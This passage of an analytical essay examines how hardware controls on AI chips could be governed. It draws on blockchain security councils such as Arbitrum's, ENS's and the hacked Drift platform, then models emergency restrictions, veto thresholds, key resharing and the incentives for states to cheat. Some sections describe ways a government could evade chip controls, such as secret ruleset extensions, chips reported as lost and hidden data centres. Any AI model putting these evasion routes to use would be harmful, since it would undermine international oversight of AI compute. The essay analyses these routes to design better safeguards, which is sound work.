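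A Security Council of 12 people can skip this process. In a "true security emergency", any nine members can install any software immediately, but they must later publish a report explaining why. Token holders elect six members at a time, and Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council* records a vote in August 2026 to lengthen their terms from one year to two. Frisson had argued for longer terms in *Security Council Election Process Improvements* because an election every six months was tiring voters and candidates. The constitution also says that no organisation should have more than three members on the council, one fewer than the four needed to block a decision.

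The token holders can remove a council member early or abolish the council's emergency powers. But abolishing the powers takes the ordinary 42 days, and the council could use them many times in that time.

Arbitrum's thresholds count against the idea that quick action should need fewer approvals. Its council needs nine signatures for emergency changes, and also for routine changes, which involve a wait of about 18 days. Goverland, a platform for following such organisations, describes an earlier arrangement in which seven members could approve a change with a 13-day delay, but an instant change needed nine. Requiring more signatures for instant changes makes sense when a council's emergency power is unlimited, because nobody has time to object. A group that could only impose short restrictions would have a better case for a low threshold.

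### What the council did in 2026

On 18 April 2026, thieves stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project, and moved about a quarter of it to Arbitrum. Two days later, the council froze that part, which was 30,766 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, worth about $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The official notice, Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), gives the time as 11:26 p.m. in New York on 21 April, but the correct date must be 20 April, because The Block published its story an hour after 11:26 p.m. on the 20th.

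To "freeze" the money, the council moved it without needing the thief's private key. In a single step, it replaced the program that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, used the new version to send a transfer in the thief's name, and restored the old version. The money went to an address from which only a further governance decision can release it.

Most of the users who replied to the notice were grateful, but several saw that the same method would work on anybody's account. One of them, Robby Greenfield, wrote that "the capability itself is not scoped to recovery". Others asked who may request such an action and what counts as an emergency. The constitution gives the example of a critical vulnerability that threatens an Arbitrum chain, but this theft began in another project's systems. The council in effect decided how far its own powers reached, and it could act without anyone else's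 agreement.

In the council's next emergency action, signing and installing the fix took 40 minutes, or 1% of the 66 hours and 26 minutes the whole process took. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's second *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the foundation told members at 00:24 British time on 22 May about a flaw that would have let anyone disable the route by which token holders' decisions reach Ethereum. The fix was ready to sign at 18:10 on 24 May, and the council had signed and installed it by 18:50.

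A lower threshold could have saved at most 40 minutes of signing, although a smaller group might also have finished its review sooner. The case was not very urgent, because an attack would have waited seven days in a queue where the council could stop it. Even so, it suggests that preparing a restriction in advance saves more time than requiring fewer signatures.

Single companies can act much faster. After hackers stole about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance in late October, Tether and Circle, which issue digital tokens worth one dollar each, blocked stolen tokens within an hour. That timing comes from Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-written news report. The two companies and Arbitrum's council together froze about $2.8 billion. Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026) reports that the council froze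 about $30 million, which is roughly 1% of that total.

The council took that money on 30 October by the same method as in April, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). It included 74.6 million ARB tokens, which carry votes. That is almost half the 150 million tokens that must vote in favour or abstain for a change to Arbitrum's software to pass. The council took these tokens from a thief, but the power to move voting tokens could, in principle, also be used to weaken the voters who are supposed to control the council.

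### A freeze with no end date

Arbitrum's constitution puts no time limit on emergency measures, so the stolen ETH stays frozen until the token holders vote to move it.

In April's case, this gave other people time to claim the money. On 1 May, families with more than $877 million in unpaid court judgments against North Korea obtained an order barring ArbitrumDAO from moving the ETH, Unchained reports. Their lawyers argued that the ETH was North Korean property. Token holders still voted 90.96% in favour of releasing it to a fund for the theft's victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

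A federal judge then allowed a transfer to Aave LLC, a company involved in the recovery, but the money would stay frozen there (yyctrader, *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*). In *Approve Release of Frozen ETH*, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), who wanted the ETH for the recovery, wrote on 11 May that the court had yet to decide whether anyone could use it. Three weeks after the council acted, neither it nor the voters could complete what the council had started.

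The money taken in October has also stayed frozen for weeks. In early December, a vote on returning it to Binance reached the minimum turnout, with 160.6 million tokens in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

If the measure lapsed automatically, those who wanted to keep it would have to persuade the rest by a known date. An automatic lapse would suit measures on chips better than freezes on stolen money, because a thief would wait for the freeze to end.

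### A council that can only cancel

The organisation behind the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, has a council with a much narrower job. Between the time the organisation's voters pass a proposal and the time it takes effect, any four of the council's eight members can cancel it, but they can't propose or amend anything, according to ENS DAO. The organisation created the council because few people voted and its treasury was large, so an attacker might have been able to buy enough votes to empty the treasury.

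Making cancellation easy makes sense here because it leaves the rules as they were, and the voters can try again. An emergency restriction on chips would change what owners can do that same day, so a mistake would do more harm.

Even this narrow power can amount to control, because anyone who captured the whole council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council. ENS DAO acknowledged this risk when it set the council up, so it allowed anyone to switch the power off permanently from 24 July 2026, two years after the council's program went live.

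The organisation moved to renew the power before that date. In *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, katherine.eth (2026) asked voters to choose a successor council that could still only cancel. It would need five signatures instead of four, and members who exceeded their mandate could be removed. To avoid a gap, it would start work before the old council finished. The emergency group continued, but the expiry date forced the organisation to reconsider the arrangement, and the new terms were stricter.

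### The Drift theft

Attackers can exploit emergency powers. Drift, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, had a five-member Security Council. Any two members could immediately change almost anything, including who administered the platform.

According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an attacker misled two members of Drift's council into signing harmful changes and kept the signatures for later. A change in the council's membership on 27 March 2026 made the signatures useless, but the attacker had collected new ones within three days. On 1 April the attacker used them to take control, loosened the limits on withdrawals and removed about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes. Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that Drift described the theft as a "rapid takeover" of its council's powers. As at Bybit, the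 attacker did not need to steal a private key.

The low threshold made the attack easier, but it was disastrous because the power was so broad. Drift needed a fast way to stop things, and the one it built could also relax every safeguard. If two members had only been able to pause withdrawals, the attacker could have closed the platform for a while but could not have emptied it this way.

Solana signatures normally expire within minutes, but the attacker used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely. Emergency orders for chips would therefore need an installation deadline, so that nobody could collect three signatures over several months and use them together later. BlockSec also recommends a delay before powerful changes take effect. For chips, a delay would defeat the purpose of an emergency restriction, but it would do much less harm if the order loosened the rules.

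### Chips and blockchains

An emergency power that can only add restrictions would be much more attractive to abuse on AI chips than it is on the Arbitrum blockchain. A government might want its rival's chips paused, whereas thieves gain nothing from pausing a blockchain and want its rules relaxed.

Mistakes would also be harder to repair than they are for Arbitrum's council, which can later return all the money if it freezes an innocent person's funds. The approvers could agree to pay for three days of lost computing, but they couldn't restore the lost time. A late restriction may be worse, since nobody can take back a dangerous model once thieves have copied it.

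Anyone can look up each transaction Arbitrum's council made. AI chips sit in private data centres, some with no outgoing connection, so outsiders could not see which chips had received an order. The approvers could publish every order and design the chips to accept only orders addressed to all chips, which would make it harder to target one owner with a secret order. But they could not prove that every chip had applied an order unless the chips sent back confirmation.

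The biggest difference is in who the members are. Arbitrum's council consists of individuals whom the same voters elect and can dismiss. Under the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members*, they are expected to live in different time zones, be reachable in an emergency and take part in drills. Governments could easily copy the drills and the on-call rota. But no electorate could dismiss the United States or China for misusing an emergency power, and a chip owner who disliked the council couldn't move to another network.

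### A 72-hour restriction on chips

Take seven approvers, of whom five must sign an ordinary rule change. An emergency procedure for them could work like this:

| Action | Signatures needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impose | 3 of 7 | One restriction from a pre-approved list applies for 72 hours |
| Cancel | 4 of 7 | The restriction ends early |
| Confirm | 5 of 7 | The restriction becomes an ordinary rule |
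| Do nothing | None | The restriction lapses after 72 hours |

The restriction would add to the current ruleset without replacing it. A chip would run a computation only if both the ruleset and the restriction allowed it, so three approvers could never permit something that five had forbidden. When the restriction lapsed, the chip would continue using its existing ruleset. Rollback protection would not block this, because the chip would not be installing an older version.

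Cancelling the restriction takes four signatures, so the other four approvers can overrule the three who imposed it. If it took five, those three could block it. Cancelling relaxes the rules only mildly, since it only restores rules that at least five approvers had accepted.

Suppose the approvers all favour the restriction and need 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24 and 72 hours to decide, as in the earlier example. The third signature arrives at hour 4. If chips use ten-minute licences and each new licence carries the restriction, the restriction applies to every chip within another ten minutes. The fifth signature arrives at hour 12 and confirms the restriction, 64 hours before it would have lapsed. Requiring five signatures from the start would have delayed the restriction by eight hours.

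The procedure depends heavily on short licences. With one-day licences, a reluctant owner could hold out until hour 28 and would then face only 48 hours of restriction. With 90-day licences that expire evenly over time, only about 3% of reluctant owners' chips would need a new licence before the restriction lapsed, and the owners could ignore the restriction on the rest.

Each chip also needs a secure clock, not just a cycle counter, to measure the 72 hours. The chip would have to stop owners from slowing the clock to extend a licence or speeding it up to end a temporary restriction early.

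Three signatures are much easier to misuse than five. With the earlier 5% risk for each approver, an attacker's chance of controlling at least three is about 1 in 270, compared with 1 in 166,000 for five. However, three approvers in a 5-of-7 group can already block every update, so the emergency procedure only adds the ability to stop work for three days.

To prevent repeated stops from becoming permanent, the chips could refuse another emergency order for 27 days after one lapses. Three approvers could then restrict computing for at most three days in every 30. The waiting period would have to apply to every restriction on the list, because otherwise the approvers could use ten different restrictions for three days each and fill the month. However, a false alarm would then leave them without the emergency power for nearly four weeks, and an attacker might raise one for that reason. Five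 approvers could still act by the ordinary route during that time.

A major power may object that three of its rivals' allies could halt its training runs. Approval could require at least one signature from each rival bloc, but each bloc could then protect its own companies by refusing to sign. Countries might more easily accept a short list of emergency measures, such as a lower cap on training runs and a pause for those already above it. The list could leave out anything that would shut down chips that serve hospitals.

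The lapse also carries a risk. If a communications failure keeps two of the five necessary approvers from signing, or if the group splits four to three in favour of the restriction, every chip returns to the old rules at hour 76, whether or not the danger has passed.

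## What happens when the approvers cannot agree

The ordinary ruleset also has an expiry date. If the approvers have not signed a new ruleset by then, every chip locks down unless the design includes a baseline ruleset to fall back on. Without a baseline, if each approver has a veto, any one of them can lock down the world's AI chips by not signing.

An approver could therefore demand something in return for its signature. The demand might have nothing to do with AI (an end to sanctions, for example), and the others would find it harder to refuse as the expiry date approached. Aarne and Petrie expect this to make the system unstable. Ansari thinks many states would reject any arrangement that put the power to disable chips in one place, because of the geopolitical leverage it would give. The usual proposal is to share that power among several countries, but if each has a veto, each also has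 that leverage. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a scheme in detail.

A shutdown would also stop the chips of the country that caused it, so the threat is most believable from the country that would lose least. If a shutdown costs country A $2 billion a day and country B $100 million, B can hold out much longer, even though A has the larger AI industry.

### Extending the old rules

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is a lifetime extension, a signed permission to keep running the current ruleset beyond its original lifetime. Because an extension doesn't change any rules, it can require fewer signatures than an update. Aarne and Petrie consider thresholds from one signature to a majority.

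Take three approvers, A, B and C, who must all sign a new ruleset. The number of signatures needed for an extension decides who can threaten whom:

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can stop every chip | Who can extend the old rules without the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one approver |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | Any one | Nobody |

If one signature is enough to extend the current ruleset, A and B cannot threaten C with a shutdown, because C can extend it alone. However, a country that likes the current rules can veto every new ruleset and extend the old one, with its bugs, forever.

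If an extension requires two signatures, A and B can together refuse to sign unless C meets a demand, such as sharing its best AI model. C cannot threaten them in the same way. If an extension requires all three signatures, each approver can make demands of the other two by threatening to refuse, just as if extensions did not exist.

Not everyone would want to remove the threat entirely. Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that a minority could use it to make the others share the benefits of AI more fairly or accept stricter safety rules. The length of an extension also matters, because a one-week extension keeps the negotiators talking, while a three-month extension lets them put off the dispute.

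### Extending them in secret

Easy extensions create the opposite danger. If all three approvers learn of a new risk and sign a stricter version 8 of the ruleset, A could still secretly sign an extension of version 7 and load it onto the chips in a few of its data centres. The chips would accept it, because the signature is genuine and nothing on them shows that version 8 exists. Rollback protection would not help, because those chips never installed version 8. A could then continue work that B and C have stopped under version 8.

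Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder to extend the old rules in secret but easier to stop the chips. If an extension needs *e* signatures from *n* approvers, *e* of them can extend the old rules in secret, and *n* − *e* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Each additional required signature raises the first number by one and lowers the second by one.

With seven approvers, requiring four signatures balances the two risks, because it takes four governments either to force through a bad change or to block a good one. This is safer than a group of three, where two governments are enough, but only if the four are not already allies.

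### Proving which version a chip runs

B and C could instead ask for remote proof of which version A's chips have installed. Once they had proof that a chip was running version 8, rollback protection would stop it from returning to version 7.

This works only for chips that A admits to having. Aarne and Petrie point out that A could report some chips as lost in transit after smuggling them to a secret data centre. The claim would be hard to disprove today. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could not trace roughly 4.5 million frontier chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

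Finding the data centre would be difficult too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Assuming 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip, a hidden site with 5,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 58 days.

The approvers could make missing chips useless by denying them operating licences, which Aarne and Petrie think would help restore confidence after a genuine loss. This works only if A cannot issue the licences itself. Under the arrangement where a licence from any one major state keeps a chip running, A could license its own "lost" chips.

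### Signing devices that number everything

Aarne and Petrie's most ambitious remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting updates or extensions. They leave the details to further research, but computer scientists have studied a very similar problem for years. When several computers keep copies of the same records, a dishonest operator may send different versions to different recipients, which is called equivocation.

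One defence is a trusted monotonic counter, a secure component whose count can only go up. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) describes how the component raises its count by one for each message and signs the message together with the new number. Anyone who receives only one of two conflicting messages will find a gap in the numbering. A counter called TrInc works this way and never gives two messages the same number, according to *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021).

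Suppose A's device signed version 7 as number 11. It now signs version 8 as number 12 and the secret extension as number 13. A chip that has received number 11 will reject number 13 until it receives number 12, the update A wanted to keep from it.

A could try signing the secret extension first, as number 12. Version 8 would then be number 13, and chips everywhere else would reject it because number 12 was missing. B and C would know that A had hidden something, but A would have a new way to block an update. Losing a file by accident would also block an update.

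A counter lets a recipient detect equivocation only if the recipient has every earlier statement, and it cannot prevent equivocation, as Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Vivisecting the Dissection*. To prevent equivocation, the device must follow a fixed rule that gives each decision its own label, and must sign only one statement under each label. A recipient can then check a statement without seeing any others, because no valid conflicting statement can exist. This requires a more complicated device, although Bessani and colleagues say the added complexity can be very modest.

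For AI chips, the label could be the approver's name and a period, such as the second quarter of 2031. Once A's device had signed version 8 for that quarter, it could not sign an extension of version 7 for the same quarter.

This would largely remove the trade-off between secret extensions and shutdown threats. If an update needs *k* of the *n* approvers' signatures, an extension needs *e*, and nobody can sign both for the same period, then both can be valid only if *k* + *e* is no more than *n*. When updates need every signature, even one-signature extensions are therefore safe. An approver that wanted to keep the old rules would have to refuse version 8 openly. A group that needs five of seven signatures for an update would have to require at least three for an extension. If it required three, blocking an extension would take five refusals.

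The scheme still has several weak points:

- Chips would have to insist on an unbroken series of periods. Otherwise, A could leave some chips idle for one quarter and revive version 7 with an extension for the next.
- A rule agreed in the middle of a period could not start until the next one. Periods would therefore have to be short, and machines would have to sign the routine extensions.
- A failed vote could hand power to the approver that caused it. If A and B sign version 8 and C then refuses, A and B have used up their signatures for that period. Only C can still extend version 7, and if extensions need two signatures, nobody can.
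- The private key must not exist anywhere else. With a spare copy on an ordinary computer, A could sign whatever it liked.

A would also have years to attack the device in its own laboratory, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that today's enclosures can keep out a nation state. But there would be only a few signing devices, so the approvers could keep them all at one site under joint guard.

An outsider could also steal a key and use it without the owner's knowledge. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) calls this "equivocating in secret" and proposes that many independent witnesses check and sign every new entry in a public record. With more than 3,000 witnesses, up to 1,000 could conspire and still be unable to rewrite the record.

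The approvers could borrow this idea by asking universities, companies and smaller states to act as witnesses. Each witness would refuse to sign two conflicting statements for the same period, but would not judge the rules themselves. If there were 3,001 witnesses and each statement needed 2,001 signatures, any two statements would share at least 1,001 signers. Two conflicting statements could therefore both pass only if at least 1,001 witnesses broke their commitment. But 1,001 witnesses could block an extension by refusing to sign it.

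### Keeping the veto on purpose

Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving the veto in place. If AI could threaten everyone's survival, they suggest, it may be right for development to continue only while all major stakeholders consent. A disagreement would then stop development. They think this would be most feasible if the veto covered only chips for AI research. Petrie and colleagues mention a narrower version, in which chips would need several states' approval for particular steps, such as a large new training run.

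A country can use a veto for reasons other than safety. If it is far behind in AI, it may want to stop the leader however safe the leader's plans are, and it can also demand concessions in return for its consent. A veto over individual training runs would at least limit what it could demand, because the rest of the world's chips would keep working.

A general veto would be most dangerous if held by a state that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips. That state could block the repair, and it could also refuse every extension and wait for everyone else's chips to lock down while its own kept running. If an extension needed only one signature, the other states could prevent the lockdown, but they would still be following rules that their rival could ignore.

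### When breaking the agreement pays

Whether a state would do this depends on what it expects to gain. Aarne and Petrie examine the question with a simple model of two rival powers. Each can keep to an agreement or secretly break it, and once one discovers that the other has cheated, both race to develop AI without restrictions. The model uses four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
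- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it was the first to cheat, or "defect".

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of zero. The expected value of cheating is therefore the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the chance of winning. Cheating does not pay if

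U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Multiplying 1.5 by the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so cheating is better than cooperating only if the chance of winning is above 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. To expect a gain from cheating, a government would have to believe its odds of winning were almost three to one.

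| Value of winning, U(W) | Risk of catastrophe, P(doom) | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 40% | Never pays |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

The result depends heavily on the value of winning, which is largely a guess. Aarne and Petrie reason that a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10, while one content with its current position would put it near 1. For the risk, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They argue the figure would be higher without international coordination.

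If the risk of doom is high enough, even a state that is certain to win does better by cooperating than by cheating. With P(W|D) equal to 1, the condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so P(doom) must be greater than 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print this threshold as 1/U(W). The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2, but when U(W) is 4, the printed one gives 25% and the correct one gives 75%. With the same U(W) and a 30% risk, a state certain to win would expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from cheating, compared with 1 from cooperating.

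The same calculation applies to a state's initial decision to join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would stay out. The other states could persuade it to join by offering concessions that raise its expected value from cooperating above 1.08.

The model's least realistic assumption is that defeat and catastrophe are equally bad. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the threshold in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68, and states would be more tempted to cheat. If catastrophe were worth −1 instead, the threshold would rise to 0.81.

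*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states in which the harm from a catastrophe can exceed what a state would gain by winning. The model sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. If both states fear the catastrophe enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less and are almost level in the race, racing is the only stable outcome. At levels of fear in between, both may prefer a joint pause but race anyway because neither trusts the other.

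Aarne and Petrie also assume that a state will always respond when it catches its rival cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats the response as a choice. In one scenario, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A leading state that discovered its rival's secret programme would rather keep waiting than restart its own, because the race might kill everyone. The rival could foresee this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The threat to respond becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. A very high risk makes an agreement unbreakable under the simpler formula, but in this scenario it removes the threat that would deter cheating.

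### Verification or enforcement

Aarne and Petrie think verification is probably more stable than enforced rules, even though a state cannot simply decide to break enforced rules. Under verification alone, cheating is easy, but the other side's chips are unrestricted, so it can respond as soon as it finds out. That keeps the cheater's chance of winning near 0.5, which makes cheating worth only about 0.68 in the main example.

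Under an enforced ruleset, a state has to find a way around the controls before it can cheat. Its rivals then remain bound by the rules until they can free their own chips from the controls, and if updates need unanimous approval, the cheater can veto any that would free them. If this delay raised the cheater's chance of winning to 0.9, cheating would be worth about 1.2, more than complying.

Gan's calculations suggest how much a slow response can matter. In the main example, two countries pause AI development, and one is six months behind the other. A secret programme started on the first day would catch up in 12 months. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a programme started two years later would need only 5.74 months. Monitoring is affordable only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months, which makes the agreement sustainable for 18.9 months. If the leader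 needs one month to restart its own programme, that falls to 14.8 months, and if it needs two, to 10.9. A ruleset that took two months to lift would therefore shorten the agreement by about two-fifths. (Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the proportions are more informative than the dates.)

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, given that undetected cheating is worth 3.2, cooperation 2.5 and an open race 1.0. Closely matched rivals need much more monitoring. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

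Aarne and Petrie's comparison leaves out how often a state would be able to cheat. Under verification, any participant could cheat at any time, whereas under enforcement only a state that had found a serious flaw could. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that verification only provides information, while enforcement makes defection less worthwhile. If flaws are rare, or if exploiting one means physically opening chips one at a time, enforcement could prevent many attempts that verification would only reveal, though a software flaw that worked on every chip at once would be far worse.

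Enforcement would also slow a collapse. When a verification agreement breaks down, every country can immediately use its existing chips for the work it had given up, which could start a very fast and dangerous race. A state that wanted to leave an enforced agreement openly would first have to make new chips without the controls, which would give the others time to react.

Enforcement becomes the more stable choice if a state could gain an unbeatable advantage within days, because learning about the violation afterwards would be little use. Aarne and Petrie thought in 2025 that, if verification were nearly instant, a state would have to gain that advantage within hours, which they did not find plausible. But governments also need time to agree on a response. If evidence arrived once a day and they took three days to agree, a cheater would have up to four days.

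The approvers could combine the two approaches, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. The chips would block a few especially dangerous kinds of training, and developers would provide verified test results for other powerful models. If only the blocked kinds of training depended on an unexpired ruleset, a government that refused to sign could no longer stop other uses of the chips.

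## Changing who belongs to the approving group

If one government keeps refusing to sign, the others may eventually want to remove it. They may also want to admit a country that has become important in AI, or replace a lost private key. Aarne and Petrie would load the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. Without a way to change those keys later, a chip assembled in 2031 would rely on approvals from the 2031 group of governments for as long as it worked. Aarne and Petrie, like Dalrymple, allow for updates that change the rules for accepting later updates.

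Approvers who sign separately can change the group's members by sending every chip a new list of public keys. If the approvers share one private key, they can also use resharing, which gives pieces of that key to different holders without changing the public key on the chip.

### A new list of signers

The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates, is designed to limit the damage when somebody steals a signing key. To replace its main list of keys, a quorum from the old list and a quorum from the new list must both sign. The old members sign to show that the change is legitimate, and the new members sign to show that they hold working private keys. Without the new members' signatures, one wrong digit in a public key could leave chips requiring a signature that nobody can produce.

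Suppose a group has three approvers, any two of whom can act, and it replaces one member at a time:

| List | Members | Signed by | Signatures that count under the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | (already on the chip) | |
| 4 | A, B, D | A, B, D | A, B |
| 5 | A, D, E | A, D, E | A, D |
| 6 | D, E, F | D, E, F | D, E |

A chip that went into storage with list 3 will reject list 6, because it has no public key for D, E or F. Its owner must install lists 4, 5 and 6 in order. The chip accepts list 4 because A and B signed it, and that list gives it D's public key. It can then accept list 5, signed by A and D, and list 6, signed by D and E. The chip then accepts rules from three governments, none of which was on its list when it went into storage. Installing the lists in order requires somebody to keep every old list available for as long as old chips exist, though the files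 are small and contain no secrets.

A and B belong to both list 3 and list 4, so their two signatures would satisfy both quorums even if D never signed. For AI chips, requiring a signature from every new member would be safer.

Someone with former members' private keys can still deceive chips that have missed a change. A thief who obtained the old keys of B and C could sign a false list 4. Chips that already had the real list 4 would reject it, but a chip still on list 3 would accept it. An expiry date would not prevent this, because the owner of an expired chip could install the false list and then a false ruleset to make the chip work again.

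As a defence, a chip could stay locked until the hash of its newest list of members matched one in a current operating licence. The licence issuer could then block a membership change but not make one. This fits a principle of The Update Framework, which does not allow keys that machines use automatically to serve in any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install.

### The same key with new holders

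FROST splits a secret using a polynomial, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, and resharing builds on that method. All the arithmetic in the example below is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

As in the FROST example, the secret is 5, the polynomial is 5 + 3*x*, and any two of the three holders can recover the secret. Their shares are 8, 11 and 14, which become 8, 0 and 3 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 2 recover the secret by multiplying their shares by the weights 2 and −1 and adding the results, which gives 2 × 8 − 1 × 0 = 16, or 5 modulo 11.

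The group now wants to pass the secret, the number 5, to five new holders so that any three of them together can use it, without anyone seeing the number during the transfer.

1. Holder 1 treats its share, 8, as a secret of its own and splits it with the polynomial 8 + *x* + *x*². Holder 2 does the same with its 0, using *x* + *x*².
2. Each of them sends every new holder one value. New holder 4, for example, receives both polynomials' values at *x* = 4.
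3. Each new holder multiplies the value from holder 1 by 2, subtracts the value from holder 2, and keeps the result.

| New holder | Value from holder 1 | Value from holder 2 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The new shares lie on the polynomial 2(8 + *x* + *x*²) − (*x* + *x*²), which is 5 + *x* + *x*² modulo 11. Any three of them determine that polynomial and therefore the secret. New holders 1, 2 and 3 use the weights 3, −3 and 1 and get 3 × 7 − 3 × 0 + 6 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11. New holders 1, 3 and 5 use the weights 6, 7 and 10 and get 104, which is also 5 modulo 11.

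Both old holders used *x* + *x*² here only to keep the arithmetic short. Real holders would choose their polynomials independently and at random, because otherwise a new holder could subtract one value from the other and learn the difference between the two old shares.

An old holder could also cheat. If holder 1 reshared 9 instead of 8, the new group would hold shares of the wrong private key, 7, and its signatures would not match the public key on any chip. Practical protocols therefore make the old holders publish commitments, so the new holders can check that they are receiving pieces of the real shares.

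Amir Herzberg and colleagues used a related idea in 1995 to protect a secret whose holders stay the same. The holders periodically refresh their shares by adding a random polynomial that is zero at *x* = 0, which changes every share but not the secret. Adding 4*x* to the original 5 + 3*x* gives 5 + 7*x*, and the three shares change from 8, 0 and 3 to 1, 8 and 4. If a thief stole holder 1's share before the refresh and holder 2's after it, the usual weights would give 2 × 8 − 8 = 8 instead of the secret, 5. To recover the secret, the thief has to steal enough shares between one refresh and the next.

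CHURP, a 2019 protocol, refreshes the shares and also changes who holds them. It was designed for blockchains, where participants come and go. During a handover, an attacker might control some members of the old group and some of the new one, so CHURP temporarily raises the number of shares needed to recover the secret.

### Old shares that still work

Resharing creates new shares without destroying the old ones. In the example, the original holders 1 and 2 can still calculate 2 × 8 − 0 and recover the secret, even though the new group requires three holders. To make the old shares useless, at least *n* − *k* + 1 of the old holders must erase theirs. That means two of the three holders in the example, or three of the seven in a 5-of-7 group.

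Nobody can prove that they have destroyed their share. A share is only a number, so a holder can copy it onto paper before destroying the storage device in front of inspectors. Destroying the device is better evidence if the device created the share itself and never reveals it, but everyone then has to trust that the device works that way. A government leaving the group might well keep its share, since storing it would cost nothing and it might be useful one day.

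Old private keys are much less of a problem with a signer list, because they stop working on each chip that installs the new list. With a joint key, old shares would still work on every chip until the approvers replaced the public key.

Chips can't detect who holds a joint key, so five members of a 5-of-7 group could pass it to five officials of a single government. The group also can't make a membership change harder than a rule change, because any five holders can recover the whole key and give it to anyone. These are further reasons to use separate signatures for rulesets. For operating licences, resharing has the advantage of allowing a signing machine to be replaced without changing the chips.

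### Lost keys

A 5-of-7 group can lose two private keys and still act, but each loss makes it less reliable. If each approver is reachable 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, the group can gather five signatures 97.4% of the time. This falls to 88.6% after one lost key and 59.0% after two. A third loss makes every further change impossible, including the one that would replace the lost keys. In a group that requires every member's signature, the first lost key has the same effect.

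The remaining approvers should therefore replace a lost key quickly by signing a list with a new public key for the same government. They would have to verify that the request came from that government, probably by meeting its representatives in person. They should treat a missing key as stolen, because someone else may have the lost device.

In case too many keys are lost, the chips could hold a second list of recovery keys, which the governments would keep in vaults. A recovery list might take effect only after 90 days, giving the ordinary approvers time to cancel it if somebody had stolen the recovery keys. But a chip owner working with the thieves could stop the cancellation from reaching the chip, so the chip would need confirmation at the end of the 90 days, such as a current operating licence with a statement that nobody had objected. Any waiting period for a membership change would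 need the same kind of confirmation.

### Expelling a member who can block the vote

Under unanimity, a member can block its own expulsion. An exception would let all the other members expel it together, but two members who support each other could still block either one's expulsion. The European Union has a similar rule for suspending a country's voting rights, which requires the other governments to agree unanimously that the country has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. When Poland and Hungary were both under investigation, each promised to protect the other, and neither lost its vote.

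The exception also becomes dangerous as the group shrinks. In a group of three, A and B could expel C. A could then expel B with a single signature, unless B acted first. The chips would need to block expulsions below a minimum group size.

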